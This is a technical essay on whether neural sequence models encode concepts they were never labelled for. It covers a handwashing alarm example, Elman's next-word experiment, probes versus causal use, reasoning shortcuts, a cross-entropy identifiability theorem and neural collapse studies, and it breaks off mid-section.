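# Whether sequence models learn concepts they were never given labels for

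## What it means for a hidden layer to encode an unlabelled concept

A sequence model is a neural network that reads an ordered series of inputs, such as words, sounds or short stretches of sensor data, and gives an output at each step or at the end. Engineers often train such a model on coarse labels, because labelling every moment of a recording by hand costs too much. The trained model may label whole recordings accurately, but it is harder to tell whether its hidden layers, the layers between input and output, also separate the smaller things that make up a recording.

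*Scaling Online Complex Event Detection with Synthetic Supervision* (Han, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes ten rules in a dataset for detecting complex events, which are events made up of simpler ones. A monitor for one of these rules only has to raise an alarm when a person starts work after using the restroom without washing their hands for 20 consecutive seconds. Clicking a mouse or typing counts as work. The data come from a microphone and a motion sensor. If the recording is split into 2.5-second windows, five minutes make 120 windows, and a proper wash fills eight in a row. The training label is 1 in the window where the violation occurs and 0 in all the others, so a five-minute recording with one violation has a single 1 and 119 zeros. Nothing in the training data marks a window as "washing" or "typing".

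The encoder is the part of the network that turns each window of raw input into a vector, a list of numbers that later parts use. An embedding is the vector that a chosen layer produces for one input or one step. The alarm is a high-level label, meaning that it applies to a composite event and not to its parts. Washing and typing are concepts, which are human categories that apply to parts of the input. A "washing" annotation on a given window would be a concept label.

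For the alarm to be right, the embeddings of washing and typing must differ in some way, because replacing washing with typing changes when the alarm should sound. Typing and clicking both count as work, so the alarm doesn't require their embeddings to differ. Eating isn't part of the rule at all. An encoder might still separate all of these activities, because keystrokes, clicks and chewing sound different before any training starts. Finding that two activities have different embeddings therefore leaves questions open, and it helps to split "encoding" a concept into three claims.

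### Present, organised, used

A concept is present in an embedding if it can be read from the embedding. By itself, this is a weak requirement. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. On the loosest usage it describes, any non-constant function of some data represents that data. The paper illustrates the problem with the retina, whose output carries the identity of the object in view, but in a form that takes much further processing to read.

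Researchers therefore limit the complexity of the model they use to detect a concept. They usually choose a linear probe, a small linear model trained on labelled examples to predict the concept from frozen embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, defines the probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the embedding, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that a linear model can recover the concept from the embeddings. Low accuracy may mean that the concept is missing or that it is encoded in a form that the probe cannot capture.

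Embeddings are organised by a concept when the embeddings of inputs that share the concept lie close together and apart from the rest, so that distance alone recovers the category. A common test is k-means clustering, which sorts points into k groups. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Researchers can plot the result using a projection, which maps the high-dimensional embeddings to two or three dimensions.

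A model uses a concept when its output depends on the information about that concept in its embedding. For example, if an alarm model uses the concept of washing, changing only the part of the embedding that encodes washing would change the alarm. Reading or plotting embeddings cannot show whether the model uses a concept.

Philosophical accounts make a similar distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses two criteria from Harding: the activations must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. Baker and colleagues also consider whether the information is useful for the current goal. The texture of a maze's walls is of no use to a rat looking for food, though it may become useful if the rat needs to climb out. Information about eating is likewise of no use for the alarm's task.

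An invented case shows how the claims come apart. Suppose the monitor's embedding of a window has just three numbers:

- the loudness of the room, from 0 to 100;
- water, which is 1 during handwashing and 0 otherwise;
- a marker, which is −1 at a flush, 1 at a keystroke or click, and 0 at any other time.

The embeddings encode washing, since the water number identifies it without error, but the distances between embeddings depend mostly on noise. Washing in a noisy room, (90, 1, 0), is about 1.4 away from typing in the same room, (90, 0, 1), and 80 away from washing in a quiet room, (10, 1, 0). Clustering would therefore group these windows by noise.

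If the water number is rescaled to be either 0 or 100, and loudness to range from 0 to 1, the windows that contain washing form a tight group of their own. But the later part of the monitor could give the water number a weight of zero and use only the time from a flush to the next keystroke or click, raising the alarm if it is under 20 seconds. This monitor would make no mistakes on recordings where everybody either washes properly or goes straight back to the keyboard. The embeddings would be organised by washing even though the output did not depend on it. The fault would show only when somebody spent a minute in the corridor and then typed with unwashed hands.

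The claims also don't form a sequence in which each one implies those before it. If the monitor has the original numbers, where loudness dominates, but its later part puts a heavy weight on water, then it uses washing even though a cluster analysis would miss it.

In real networks, the information a probe can read from a layer can also differ from the information the network uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects and then copied activations from one image's run into another's. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the object patches with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying those patches' activations did not change the output. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but copying their activations flipped the answer between one and two. The count was the model's training label,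 so the experiment tests whether the model uses what a probe can read, not whether it learns concepts without labels.

A language-model case is less stark. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness and split the model's activations into many separate features. Removing features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's own output flipped 6 percent of the model's True/False answers. Removing features that ranked high for both flipped 13 to 27 percent, depending on how many were removed, compared with 1 percent for random features. The probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, but a feature's heavy weight in the probe did not establish that the model relied on that feature.

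### Degrees of "no concept labels"

The phrase "without concept labels" covers several different arrangements, and the same cluster of washing embeddings means something different under each.

In the strictest arrangement, every part of the monitor learns from raw sensor data and the alarm, without any concept labels. Any information the embeddings contain about washing must then come from the alarm, the sensor data, or the way the network is built.

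More often, the labels are absent only from the final stage. Researchers first train an encoder on clips with activity labels, freeze it, and then train the rest of the system on the alarm. Han and colleagues do this with 1,000 labelled clips across nine activities, and they state that their claim about high-level supervision applies only to the later stages. This is upstream supervision, so a later layer that groups time windows of washing together may have inherited that grouping from the encoder.

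A designer can also write into the program the rule that links concepts to the high-level label, such as "restroom, then work, with no 20-second wash between". The network then only has to identify which concept each window shows. It gets no concept labels in the ordinary sense, but the rule specifies how many relevant concepts there are and how they combine, which an alarm alone does not. Two of the comparison systems in Han and colleagues' experiments apply the true rules, though both also rely on a classifier trained on activity labels.

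Plain next-item prediction uses no human labels. The target at each step is the next item in the sequence. A monitor trained this way would predict the next window of sensor data, and the alarm would not be used in its training. Language models learn this way, and so did the network that started this line of research.

### Elman's next-word experiment

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, asked whether a network could learn classes of words from word order alone. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", from 29 words and a set of templates. Each template was a sequence of word classes, such as a human noun, a verb of eating and a food noun. Elman joined the sentences into one stream of about 27,000 words with no breaks between them. Each word entered the network as a vector of 31 numbers, with a 1 in a position unique to that word and 0 everywhere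 else. "Cat" was exactly as far from "dog" as from "smash", so the vectors carried no information about a word's class.

The network had 31 input units, 150 hidden units and 31 output units. Another 150 context units held a copy of the hidden layer from the previous step, so each hidden vector depended on the current word and the words before it. Elman trained the network to predict the next word, over six passes through the stream.

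Elman's network could not predict the exact next word, because many words can follow "woman". Its error against the word that came next was 0.88, hardly better than the 1.0 that a network would score by outputting zeros. Elman therefore compared the outputs with how often each word followed a given sentence beginning in the training data. The error on that measure was 0.053, which showed that the network had come close to the right probabilities.

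He then froze the weights, ran the stream through the network again and saved the hidden vector at every step. For each of the 29 words, he averaged its vectors across every context and applied hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest vectors first and continues until all of them are in one tree. The tree grouped the words into classes whose names had never appeared in training. It split into verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took an object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, with the animate ones split into humans and animals and the inanimate ones into groups that included food and breakable things.

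In a further test, Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", and ran the network on the new sentences without further training. "Zog" took the same position "man" had occupied. Because the network had not learned anything about "zog", this position must have come largely from the words around it.

The main doubt also concerns this averaging. In a comment that Elman prints as a footnote, Tony Plate pointed out that averaging could create the groups by itself. A hidden vector carries traces of the preceding words, and words of one class follow similar words, so their averages would be alike even in a network that had learned nothing. Plate suggested clustering the individual vectors instead. Elman reports that when he did so, the tree kept its shape and no occurrence of one word fell into another word's branch. This answers Plate's objection as he stated it, but showing that the groups depend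 on learning would also require the same analysis on a network with random weights. Occurrences of one word share an input vector, so they might well stay together in an untrained network too.

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's simulation and got a worse tree, with nouns and verbs poorly separated. Their network also predicted less well (an error of 0.2, where Elman had about 0.05), which may be part of the reason. The groups became much cleaner when they averaged the hidden vectors by the next word instead of the word just read, so the categories that appear depend in part on a choice the analyst makes after training. They also clustered the words without a network, using the probabilities of what follows each word in the data, and got a tree much like their network's. This suggests that the hidden layer reflects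 statistics already in the sequences. Those statistics came from templates Elman had written using the same word classes he later found.

This narrows what the groups are without making them unreal. Elman wrote that "the content of the categories is not known to the network", which had no way to connect "dragon" with anything outside the word stream. He also never altered a hidden vector to see whether the prediction changed, so the experiment is evidence about whether the groups are present and how they are organised, but not about whether the network uses them.

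Later theory explains why prediction should produce such groups. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, start from a table S with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the word follows that context in the training data and 0 otherwise. Subtracting each column's mean gives a centred table S̃, and the singular value decomposition S̃ = UΣVᵀ breaks it into independent patterns, ordered by size. Under their assumptions, word embeddings take their directions from UΣ^(1/2) and context embeddings from VΣ^(1/2), up to a shared rotation. Words that follow the same contexts have similar rows in S, so they get similar embeddings.

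In their small example, with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the largest pattern separates animals from plants, and the next separates mammals from other animals. The model also learns larger patterns sooner. The derivation assumes that each context's embedding can take any value and that there are at least as many dimensions as words. Real language models don't meet these conditions, so the derivation explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a given network will follow it.

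A concept can remain present in a model after the training objective has become less sensitive to it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 concepts, including part of speech and noun type, through full-sized training runs of two language models with roughly 410 million and one billion parameters. At each of 19 points, they measured how well a probe could read the concept. They also measured how strongly the prediction error responded to changes along the probe's directions, subtracting the same measure for a probe with random labels. For most concepts, this response first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement. In the examples they show for part of speech and noun type, it then declined while the concept stayed readable.

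Elman's result does not carry over to the alarm without further argument. In his task every step had a target, and the odds of the next word depended directly on the class of the current one. The alarm's target is zero in nearly every window, whether the person is eating, walking or brushing their teeth.

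## What high-level labels force an encoder to distinguish

The hygiene alarm requires an encoder to separate washing from typing, but not typing from clicking. Before training anything, an engineer can use automata theory, the study of simple machines that read sequences of symbols, to test which distinctions a labelling rule requires.

### When two activities may share an embedding

Two activities, a and b, are interchangeable if, for all sequences of activities x and y, including empty ones, the sequence x, a, y has the same correct labels as x, b, y. Automata theorists call this relation the syntactic congruence of the rule, although here it only has to compare single activities.

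Suppose an encoder processes each window separately and gives a and b the same embedding. The later layers then receive the same input for both sequences and produce the same output. If a and b are not interchangeable, the correct labels differ for some x and y, so at least one output is wrong. A network that makes no errors on any sequence must therefore give different embeddings to any two activities that are not interchangeable, but it may give interchangeable activities the same embedding.

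Han and colleagues publish the state machine that produces the alarm's labels, a short program that moves between a limited number of states as it reads the activities. The nine activities in their data are walking, sitting, toothbrushing, clicking, typing, eating, drinking, flushing the toilet and washing hands. The machine responds to flushing, washing and work (clicking or typing), and the other five activities have the same effect as each other. An encoder trained on this alarm alone could give eating, drinking, walking, sitting and toothbrushing a single embedding without causing any errors.

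The test should use the program that produces the labels, because a verbal description can mislead. Another rule in the dataset raises an alarm if a meal starts without a 20-second handwash in the previous two minutes. In the program, typing after a wash makes the hands dirty again but walking does not, so "wash, type, eat" sets off the alarm and "wash, walk, eat" doesn't. The encoder therefore has to tell typing from walking. The rule's wording alone would make the two interchangeable, since both end a meal and neither cleans the hands.

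An error-free hygiene monitor must use the difference between washing and typing, so some of its embeddings must contain that difference. The embeddings need not be organised by it, because a later layer can amplify a small difference.

Even when the labels allow an encoder to merge two activities, training may not merge them, because they may already differ in the raw sound. However, long training often leads to neural collapse, in which examples with the same label are pulled towards a single point in a classifier's last layer, even if they come from different activities.

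The argument so far applies to an encoder that handles one window at a time. In later layers, which combine windows, two histories may share a hidden state if every possible continuation has the same correct labels after both. With 2.5-second windows, the hygiene alarm needs nine states: one for when no toilet visit is outstanding, and eight for when one is and zero to seven windows of washing are complete. The monitor must therefore distinguish being halfway through the required wash from having just turned on the tap, but it doesn't need to distinguish typing from handwashing that doesn't follow a toilet visit.

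A layer that held only this memory would group windows by progress through the rule, splitting washing into several groups and merging some washing with typing. A cluster analysis of that layer might find no "washing" group even if the monitor never makes a mistake. The same reasoning applies to all ten of Han and colleagues' rules, because each needs only a finite number of states.

### Eating and drinking under three rules

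Three of those rules place different demands on the same pair of activities.

Under the meal rule, a meal starts with either eating or drinking. Replacing one with the other never changes a label, so an encoder may merge them.

A second rule detects a routine in which a person brushes their teeth, then eats and drinks in either order, with other activities allowed in between. "Brush, walk, eat, walk, drink" completes the routine. If the person eats again instead of drinking, the routine is incomplete, so the encoder has to distinguish eating from drinking. But if eating and drinking are swapped throughout every recording, all the labels stay the same, so the encoder cannot learn from the labels which activity is eating and which is drinking.

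The third rule detects a rest of at least three minutes between eating and working. Eating, sitting for four minutes and then typing satisfies it, but the same sequence starting with drinking does not. Exchanging eating and drinking therefore changes the labels, which rules out the exchange.

Whether a swap matters depends on what comes after the encoder. In an ordinary network, the later layers learn together with the encoder, and the vectors have no names. If training swapped the vectors for eating and drinking, it would also find later weights to match. An analyst who clustered the embeddings would see two groups and name them by looking at their members. But if an engineer has written the rule into a program, and the encoder must output the symbol "eat" or "drink" for it to read, a swap is a real error, and under the routine rule no amount of training data would reveal it.

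The encoder can assign the two symbols to the two activities in four ways: correctly, swapped, "eat" for both, or "drink" for both. For the table, we assume that the encoder gets all other activities right and that the training sequences cover every relevant case.

| Rule | Assignments that keep every label correct | Embeddings of eating and drinking | Symbols passed to a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
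| Clean hands before a meal | All four | May coincide | Could be merged or exchanged |
| Brush, then eat and drink in either order | Correct and exchanged | Must differ | Could be exchanged |
| Rest between eating and work | Correct only | Must differ | Must be correct |

The third rule identifies eating more firmly than drinking. As worded, it treats drinking no differently from sitting or walking, so an encoder with more symbols available could output "sit" for every drink. The meal rule prevents this, because drinking starts a meal and sitting doesn't. Checking all ten rules this way shows that no two of the nine activities are interchangeable.

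That result covers every possible sequence, but a training set contains only some of them. In Han and colleagues' training data, the meal alarm, which does not distinguish eating from drinking, occurs in 30.6 percent of the five-minute recordings. The events that do distinguish them are much rarer, with the routine occurring in 11.9 percent and the post-meal rest in 7.4 percent. A network could therefore confuse eating and drinking quite often and still score well on most recordings.

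### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers who combine neural networks with logical rules use the term "reasoning shortcuts" for wrong assignments that produce right answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work on them. Its main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will stop correctly every time. But if somebody reuses that network in an ambulance, which is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are people in the road.

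The definition needs three ingredients. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an input, let β be the fixed rule that turns concepts into a label, and let α(g) be the combination the network reports when the truth is g. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity (the map that reports every concept correctly) and

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that the network could learn and that satisfy the equation, minus one for the correct map. This count assumes that each input shows one definite combination of concepts and that each combination has one label. It covers deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always gives the same output for the same combination.

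In one of the review's examples, a network is given pictures of two handwritten digits and trained only on their sum. The two training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network reads each picture separately and assigns each of the four digit shapes a value from 0 to 9. Ten ordered pairs of values add up to 9, and six add up to 5, so 60 assignments predict both labels correctly. Of these, 59 are shortcuts that misread some of the digits.

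The number of assignments that fit the labels grows fast when a rule ignores distinctions between concepts. If a rule treats M concepts as interchangeable, the encoder can report each one as any of the M, which gives M^M possible assignments. The hygiene alarm treats clicking and typing as interchangeable, and does the same with the five activities that play no role in its rule. If the encoder outputs one of nine activity symbols for each window, 2² × 5⁵ = 12,500 assignments give the right alarm on every possible sequence, but only one of them identifies every activity correctly.

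Shortcuts that exchange symbols also occur in tasks that unfold over time. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which an agent must reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, and then a door, while avoiding lava. The agent's network can swap the symbols for the pickaxe and the gem without losing any reward. For the temporal rules common in this field, a counting algorithm found very large numbers of such shortcuts. Within single tasks, they renamed concepts without merging them, so they caused problems only when researchers tried to reuse the concepts in new tasks.

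Most sequence models learn the rule as well as the concepts. They can therefore produce the right labels from wrong concepts, a wrong rule, or both, and Marconato and colleagues call these failures joint reasoning shortcuts. There can be far more of them than there are shortcuts under a fixed rule. Merely swapping symbols between concepts is no longer harmful, because an analyst can rename the concepts after training. But renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged, for example by giving eating and drinking the same output.

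### Remedies, and what they assume

The most obvious remedy is to train on more tasks that share the same concepts. In the digit example, an extra label for whether the first digit is larger reduces the 60 assignments to 15. A label for the product instead reduces them to four. Sum and product together don't leave only the correct assignment for those two examples, although Marconato and colleagues write that they do. Neither operation depends on order, so 4 and 5 can still be swapped, and so can 2 and 3. Using the product and the comparison together leaves a single assignment. Much the same is true of the eating and drinking rules, where adding a task helps if it breaks the remaining symmetry, which a second symmetric task may not do.

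More varied data can have the same effect without a new task. If the network is also trained on two 5s with the label 10, it has to read 5 correctly, which also determines how it must read 4. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the label 8 then determines how it must read 3 and 2.

Concept labels address the problem directly, but in the worst case a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, because it can fit the labelled combinations and get the others wrong. Another version uses only a few labelled examples per concept and classifies inputs by their distance from the average embedding of those examples. In theory, this can remove as many shortcuts as full concept labels. However, the proof assumes that the concepts already form separable clusters in the embedding space, so it is not evidence that high-level labels produce such clusters.

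Limiting the architecture helps by reducing the number of wrong maps the network can learn. Suppose the label states whether two binary digits differ. A network that reads both digits together can learn 16 maps that always give the right label, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same encoder has to read each digit separately, the only shortcut left is swapping 0 and 1. If the label is instead the sum of the digits, no shortcuts are left with this encoder. An encoder that processes sensor data one window at a time is limited in a similar way, since it cannot classify a window as typing merely because a flush came before it.

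Another option is to train the network to reconstruct its input from the concepts it reports. This penalises mergers, because a network that uses one symbol for two different-looking digits cannot reconstruct both well, but it does not penalise exchanges. In the published tests that the review summarises, none of the four remedies tried on the driving task, including concept labels, removed every shortcut.

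The theory guarantees that if there are no deterministic shortcuts and data is unlimited, any network that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the correct concepts. The guarantee also requires that when the network splits its probability between two concept combinations that have different labels, the fixed rule gives every label a lower probability than the highest it gives any label for either combination alone.

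The guarantees are weaker with limited data and imperfect training. For inputs with k parts that all pass through the same encoder, Marconato and colleagues present a bound in which a label error of ε limits the concept error to at most the order of ε^(1/k). Ignoring constants, a label error of 1 percent gives a bound of 10 percent for two parts, but 96 percent for a recording of 120 windows. The bound also requires a different label for each sequence that repeats one concept throughout. A single yes-or-no label has only two values, so it cannot meet this condition for more than two activities.

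### When a classifier recovers hidden factors

Ordinary classifiers, with no rule written in, often contain information that nobody labelled, and none of this explains why. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proves that under certain conditions they must contain such information.

Their theorem assumes that each input x is generated from a hidden vector z of length 1 in d dimensions, where directions stand for factors such as size or colour. Each class c has its own direction v_c, and the hidden vectors of its members scatter around v_c with a density proportional to exp(κ v_c · z). A larger κ means a tighter scatter. A continuous function g maps z to x, and no two hidden vectors give the same input.

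The network has an encoder f with a d-dimensional output and a linear classifier with a weight vector w_c for each class. It trains on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which penalises giving the correct class a low probability. According to the theorem, the embedding h(z) = f(g(z)) is a linear function of z if training reaches the lowest possible loss and the class directions are varied enough.

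The proof rests on what a perfect classifier must output. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true probabilities of the classes given the input. Take two equally common classes, a and b, and compare the logarithms of their probabilities. The normalising terms cancel on both sides, which leaves

β(w_a − w_b) · h(z) = κ(v_a − v_b) · z,

where β is now a scale that the network learns. The left side is linear in the embedding and the right side is linear in the hidden factors. A single pair of classes gives one such equation. If d pairs have differences v_a − v_b that point in independent directions, the equations determine z completely, and z is then an invertible linear function of the embedding. This takes at least d + 1 classes.

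A linear probe could then recover each hidden factor, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that embeddings group by any of them. An invertible linear map can stretch one factor a hundredfold and shrink another, so nearest neighbours in the embedding may differ from those in z.

In simulations that matched the assumptions, with five hidden dimensions and 100 classes, a linear map from the embeddings explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the hidden factors. With ten classes, it explained 97.5 percent. The figure fell to 82.1 percent with 20 dimensions and 100 classes, and to 65.5 percent when the classes were very tightly concentrated. Ten classes is more than the six the theorem requires for five dimensions, so these simulations don't test what happens with too few classes.

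Reizinger and colleagues trained image networks to predict only an object's category, then measured how well a linear model could recover other properties from the embeddings. On a set of rendered three-dimensional shapes, the correlation between predicted and true object size was 0.99 using a convolutional network's embeddings and 0.21 using raw pixels. On dSprites, a set of simple drawings, the correlation for horizontal position was 0.99 using embeddings and 0.92 using pixels.

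The theorem cannot explain the dSprites result. The dataset combines three shapes with every size and position, so an object's shape carries no information about its position. The log-odds of one shape against another therefore don't depend on position, and an ideal classifier could discard it. Position survives anyway, which suggests that it carried over from the input. The comparison with raw pixels doesn't show how much training contributed, because a network with random weights might also make position easy to read. Reizinger and colleagues did include untrained networks in a later test on photographs, and linear models could recover some factors from them, such as whether an image was unusually dark or bright.

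### How far the theorems reach with a few binary labels

Next-item prediction fits the conditions of the cross-entropy theorem fairly well, because there are often thousands of possible next items, the outcome is uncertain, and every step has a target. The first part of the proof also requires no specific assumptions about the hidden factors. In any model that ends in a linear layer and a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), a perfect fit means that the embedding is linearly related to the log-odds of the possible next items.

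Suppose the context makes a concept certain, and the next item depends on the context only through that concept. Then all contexts with the same concept give the same log-odds for the next item. If the output weights vary in enough directions, these contexts also have the same embedding. This is an idealised version of the word groups Elman found. Two concepts that give the same odds for every next item would also share an embedding, however different they seem to a person.

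Going beyond this idealised case requires assumptions about how concepts generate the data. Reizinger and colleagues cite an earlier proof that separately trained classifiers learn embeddings related by a linear map, but this relates the embeddings only to each other, not to the true factors. Marconato and colleagues cite recent attempts to establish guarantees for large pretrained models, and consider it an open question how these relate to shortcuts when the guarantees don't hold.

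A yes-or-no alarm is a much poorer fit. Two classes give one equation, so in the theorem's model only one direction of z is certain to be recoverable. Ten separate alarms give at most ten equations, but these may still not distinguish nine activities, because they concern events. Each equation fixes the odds that a particular event is complete in the current window, given everything so far. In a quiet stretch of a recording, those odds can be close to zero for all ten events, whatever the person is doing.

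The labels also differ from those the theorem assumes. In the theorem's model the classes overlap, so every hidden vector could have come from any class and the log-odds are finite. When a rule generates the labels and the activities are clear from the sensor data, the labels are certain and the ideal log-odds are infinite. Training can then keep lowering the loss by enlarging the weights without ever reaching a minimum. The equation above also assumes equally common classes, but the alarm's labels are almost all zeros. To handle this imbalance, Han and colleagues train with focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. Focal loss is not generally lowest at the true probabilities, so even the first step of the proof does not carry over directly.

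## Experiments that change the training labels

An encoder trained on the hygiene alarm can give eating and drinking the same embedding without causing an error, but the theory doesn't imply that it will. To see what happens in practice, researchers take data whose true categories they know, train a network on coarser or different labels, and look for the original categories in its hidden layers.

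Most of these experiments used images. An image classifier is a reasonable stand-in for an encoder that reads one window of sensor data at a time, because both turn a single input into a vector, but it represents the rest of the monitor less well. Every image has its own informative label, while nearly every window in a recording is labeled 0. The training signal from the alarm also reaches the encoder only through the layers that combine the windows.

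### Neural collapse

In neural collapse, examples with the same label move towards a single point in a classifier's last hidden layer. This usually happens when training continues long after the classifier has stopped making errors on its training data. Papyan and colleagues named the effect in 2020 and also found that the points for different labels move towards equal distances from one another.

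Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, measure the pull towards a single point with a ratio. Let Σ_W be the covariance of the embeddings around the mean of their own class, averaged over the C classes, and let Σ_B be the covariance of the class means around the overall mean. Then

NC₁ = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and † marks the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix has none. Collapse means that NC₁ approaches zero.

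Much of the theory of collapse treats each embedding as a free variable that training can place anywhere. The inputs then don't affect the result, so if airplanes and dogs share a label, their embeddings should end up at the same point. The title of *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) indicates that the theory also covers transformers, the networks behind most language models.

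Points that share a label can still form separate groups when the ratio of the spread within labels to the distance between them is near zero. Suppose the points for two labels are 100 units apart, and one of the labels covers both airplanes and dogs. If the airplanes all lie within 0.01 of one spot and the dogs within 0.01 of another spot one unit away, the ratio is tiny, but a linear probe can still separate airplanes from dogs without error.

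### Ten classes under five labels

Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of structure in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes in pairs by list position, regardless of meaning: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on the five merged labels until it made no errors on the training images. NC₁ fell towards zero and the five class means spread out evenly, as neural collapse predicts.

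The researchers computed the average squared distance between embeddings for every pair of the ten original classes. If only the labels mattered, an image of an airplane would end up as close to images of dogs, which shared its label, as to images of other airplanes. Early in training, each of the ten classes drew together separately, and the classes that shared a label moved closer to each other later. Even after 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), images were closer to others of their original class than to images of the class that shared their label.

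In the reverse experiment, Yang and colleagues split each class at random into two labels, so that nothing in an image indicated which of the two it had. Ten groups again formed first. The network later separated the two halves of each class, presumably by memorising them, but the ten classes remained visible in the distances.

They also tried to rebuild the original classes without the original labels. For the images under each merged label, they used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map designed to keep neighbours together, then split the map into two groups with k-means. They used the resulting ten groups as labels to train a linear classifier on the full embeddings. It correctly classified over 93 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten true labels.

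Dividing the images by merged label before clustering, and using the true number of classes, made the classes easier to recover. Clustering doesn't name the groups, so Yang and colleagues tried every way of matching groups to classes and reported the best score. With two groups under each label, choosing the best match can't lift a meaningless split much above 50 percent, so it doesn't explain a score of 93 percent. Using t-SNE is a more serious limitation because it can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Clustering its output shows that images of the same class are neighbours, but not how far apart the classes are. The measured distances are better evidence of that.

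The network may have represented airplanes and dogs separately because they look so different. No single visual feature identifies "airplane or dog", so a network probably has to recognise each of them to assign their shared label. When the merged classes look alike, one feature may be enough for both.

Results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the dataset's 20 official group labels, each covering five related classes. In t-SNE plots, bicycles were mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, but the bicycles and motorcycles lay apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the classes under each label separated much better. In synthetic data, where they could set how similar two subclasses were, the embeddings again separated only if the subclasses were different enough.

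The result also depends on the network, so the data and labels alone are not enough to predict whether the original classes will stay distinct. A DenseNet kept the ten groups much as ResNet-18 did, but a VGG network did not separate the merged classes at any stage of training. Yang and colleagues leave the reason open. VGG lacks the shortcut connections that carry information past intermediate layers in ResNet and DenseNet, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a plain two-layer network kept subclasses apart in their synthetic experiments.

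### A theorem about four clusters

Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network separates merged groups in one artificial setting. The data come from four clusters in d dimensions. The cluster means have length τ and are at right angles to one another, and each example is a cluster mean plus random noise with variance κ² in every dimension. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label −1. The network has one hidden layer of m neurons and adds up their outputs. Each neuron computes the dot product z = w · x of its weights and the input, and outputs z³/3 when z is small.

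For a cluster with label +1 and mean μ, gradient descent raises w · μ at a rate proportional to (w · μ)², apart from a small effect of the noise. If w · μ starts positive, the neuron responds more and more strongly to that cluster, but if it starts negative, it rises towards zero and stalls. Because the starting weights are random, about a quarter of the neurons begin with a positive product for cluster 1 and a negative one for cluster 2, and another quarter begin with the reverse. After training, the two clusters therefore activate different sets of neurons, although they have the same label. Under the theorem, two examples from cluster 1 end up far closer together in the hidden layer than an example from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

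The conditions are demanding:

- The number of training examples, n, must be much smaller than d^(1/3).
- The ratio c = 8κ√d/τ, which compares the typical length of the noise with the length of the means, must lie well between n^(1/2)d^(−1/4) and n^(1/2)d^(−1/6).
- The starting weights, which have variance ω², must satisfy d^(−1/4)n^(1/2)/c ≪ τω ≪ 1/√(log m).
- The learning rate η must be small, and training must stop after a number of steps of the order of 1/(ηωτ³).

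In Yang and colleagues' example, n = d^0.32, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions, so a million dimensions would allow about 83 examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each. The proof also covers only the part of training in which the neurons' inputs stay small. It explains how separate groups can form under one label, but it doesn't address whether they remain after collapse.

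### Groups larger than any label

Changing the labels can also create groups that are broader than any label. *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* (Peterson, Soulos and colleagues, 2018) compares two copies of one image network, one trained on 1,000 narrow labels, such as "Dalmatian", and the other on broader labels, such as "dog". Hierarchical clustering of the embeddings found no clear structure in the first network, but found three main branches in the second: dogs, other natural things, and artificial things. Neither set of labels contained the distinction between natural and artificial. However, the labels may not be the only difference between the networks, because the researchers downloaded the first already trained and trained the second themselves.

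*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trains a network on only four labels. The four classes overlapped in a plot of embeddings from a network trained on 1,000 classes, but were farther apart in a plot from the four-label network. The paper argues that the coarse labels changed the arrangement of the embeddings as well as dividing them less finely. However, the four labels came from the main directions of variation in the 1,000-class network, so they depended on finer labels, which is a form of upstream supervision.

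### When unneeded features fade

Training may make a concept harder to read without removing it. To detect this, researchers need to know how easy the concept was to read beforehand.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to report one of the three features. They then trained linear probes for all three features on the frozen network and on an untrained copy.

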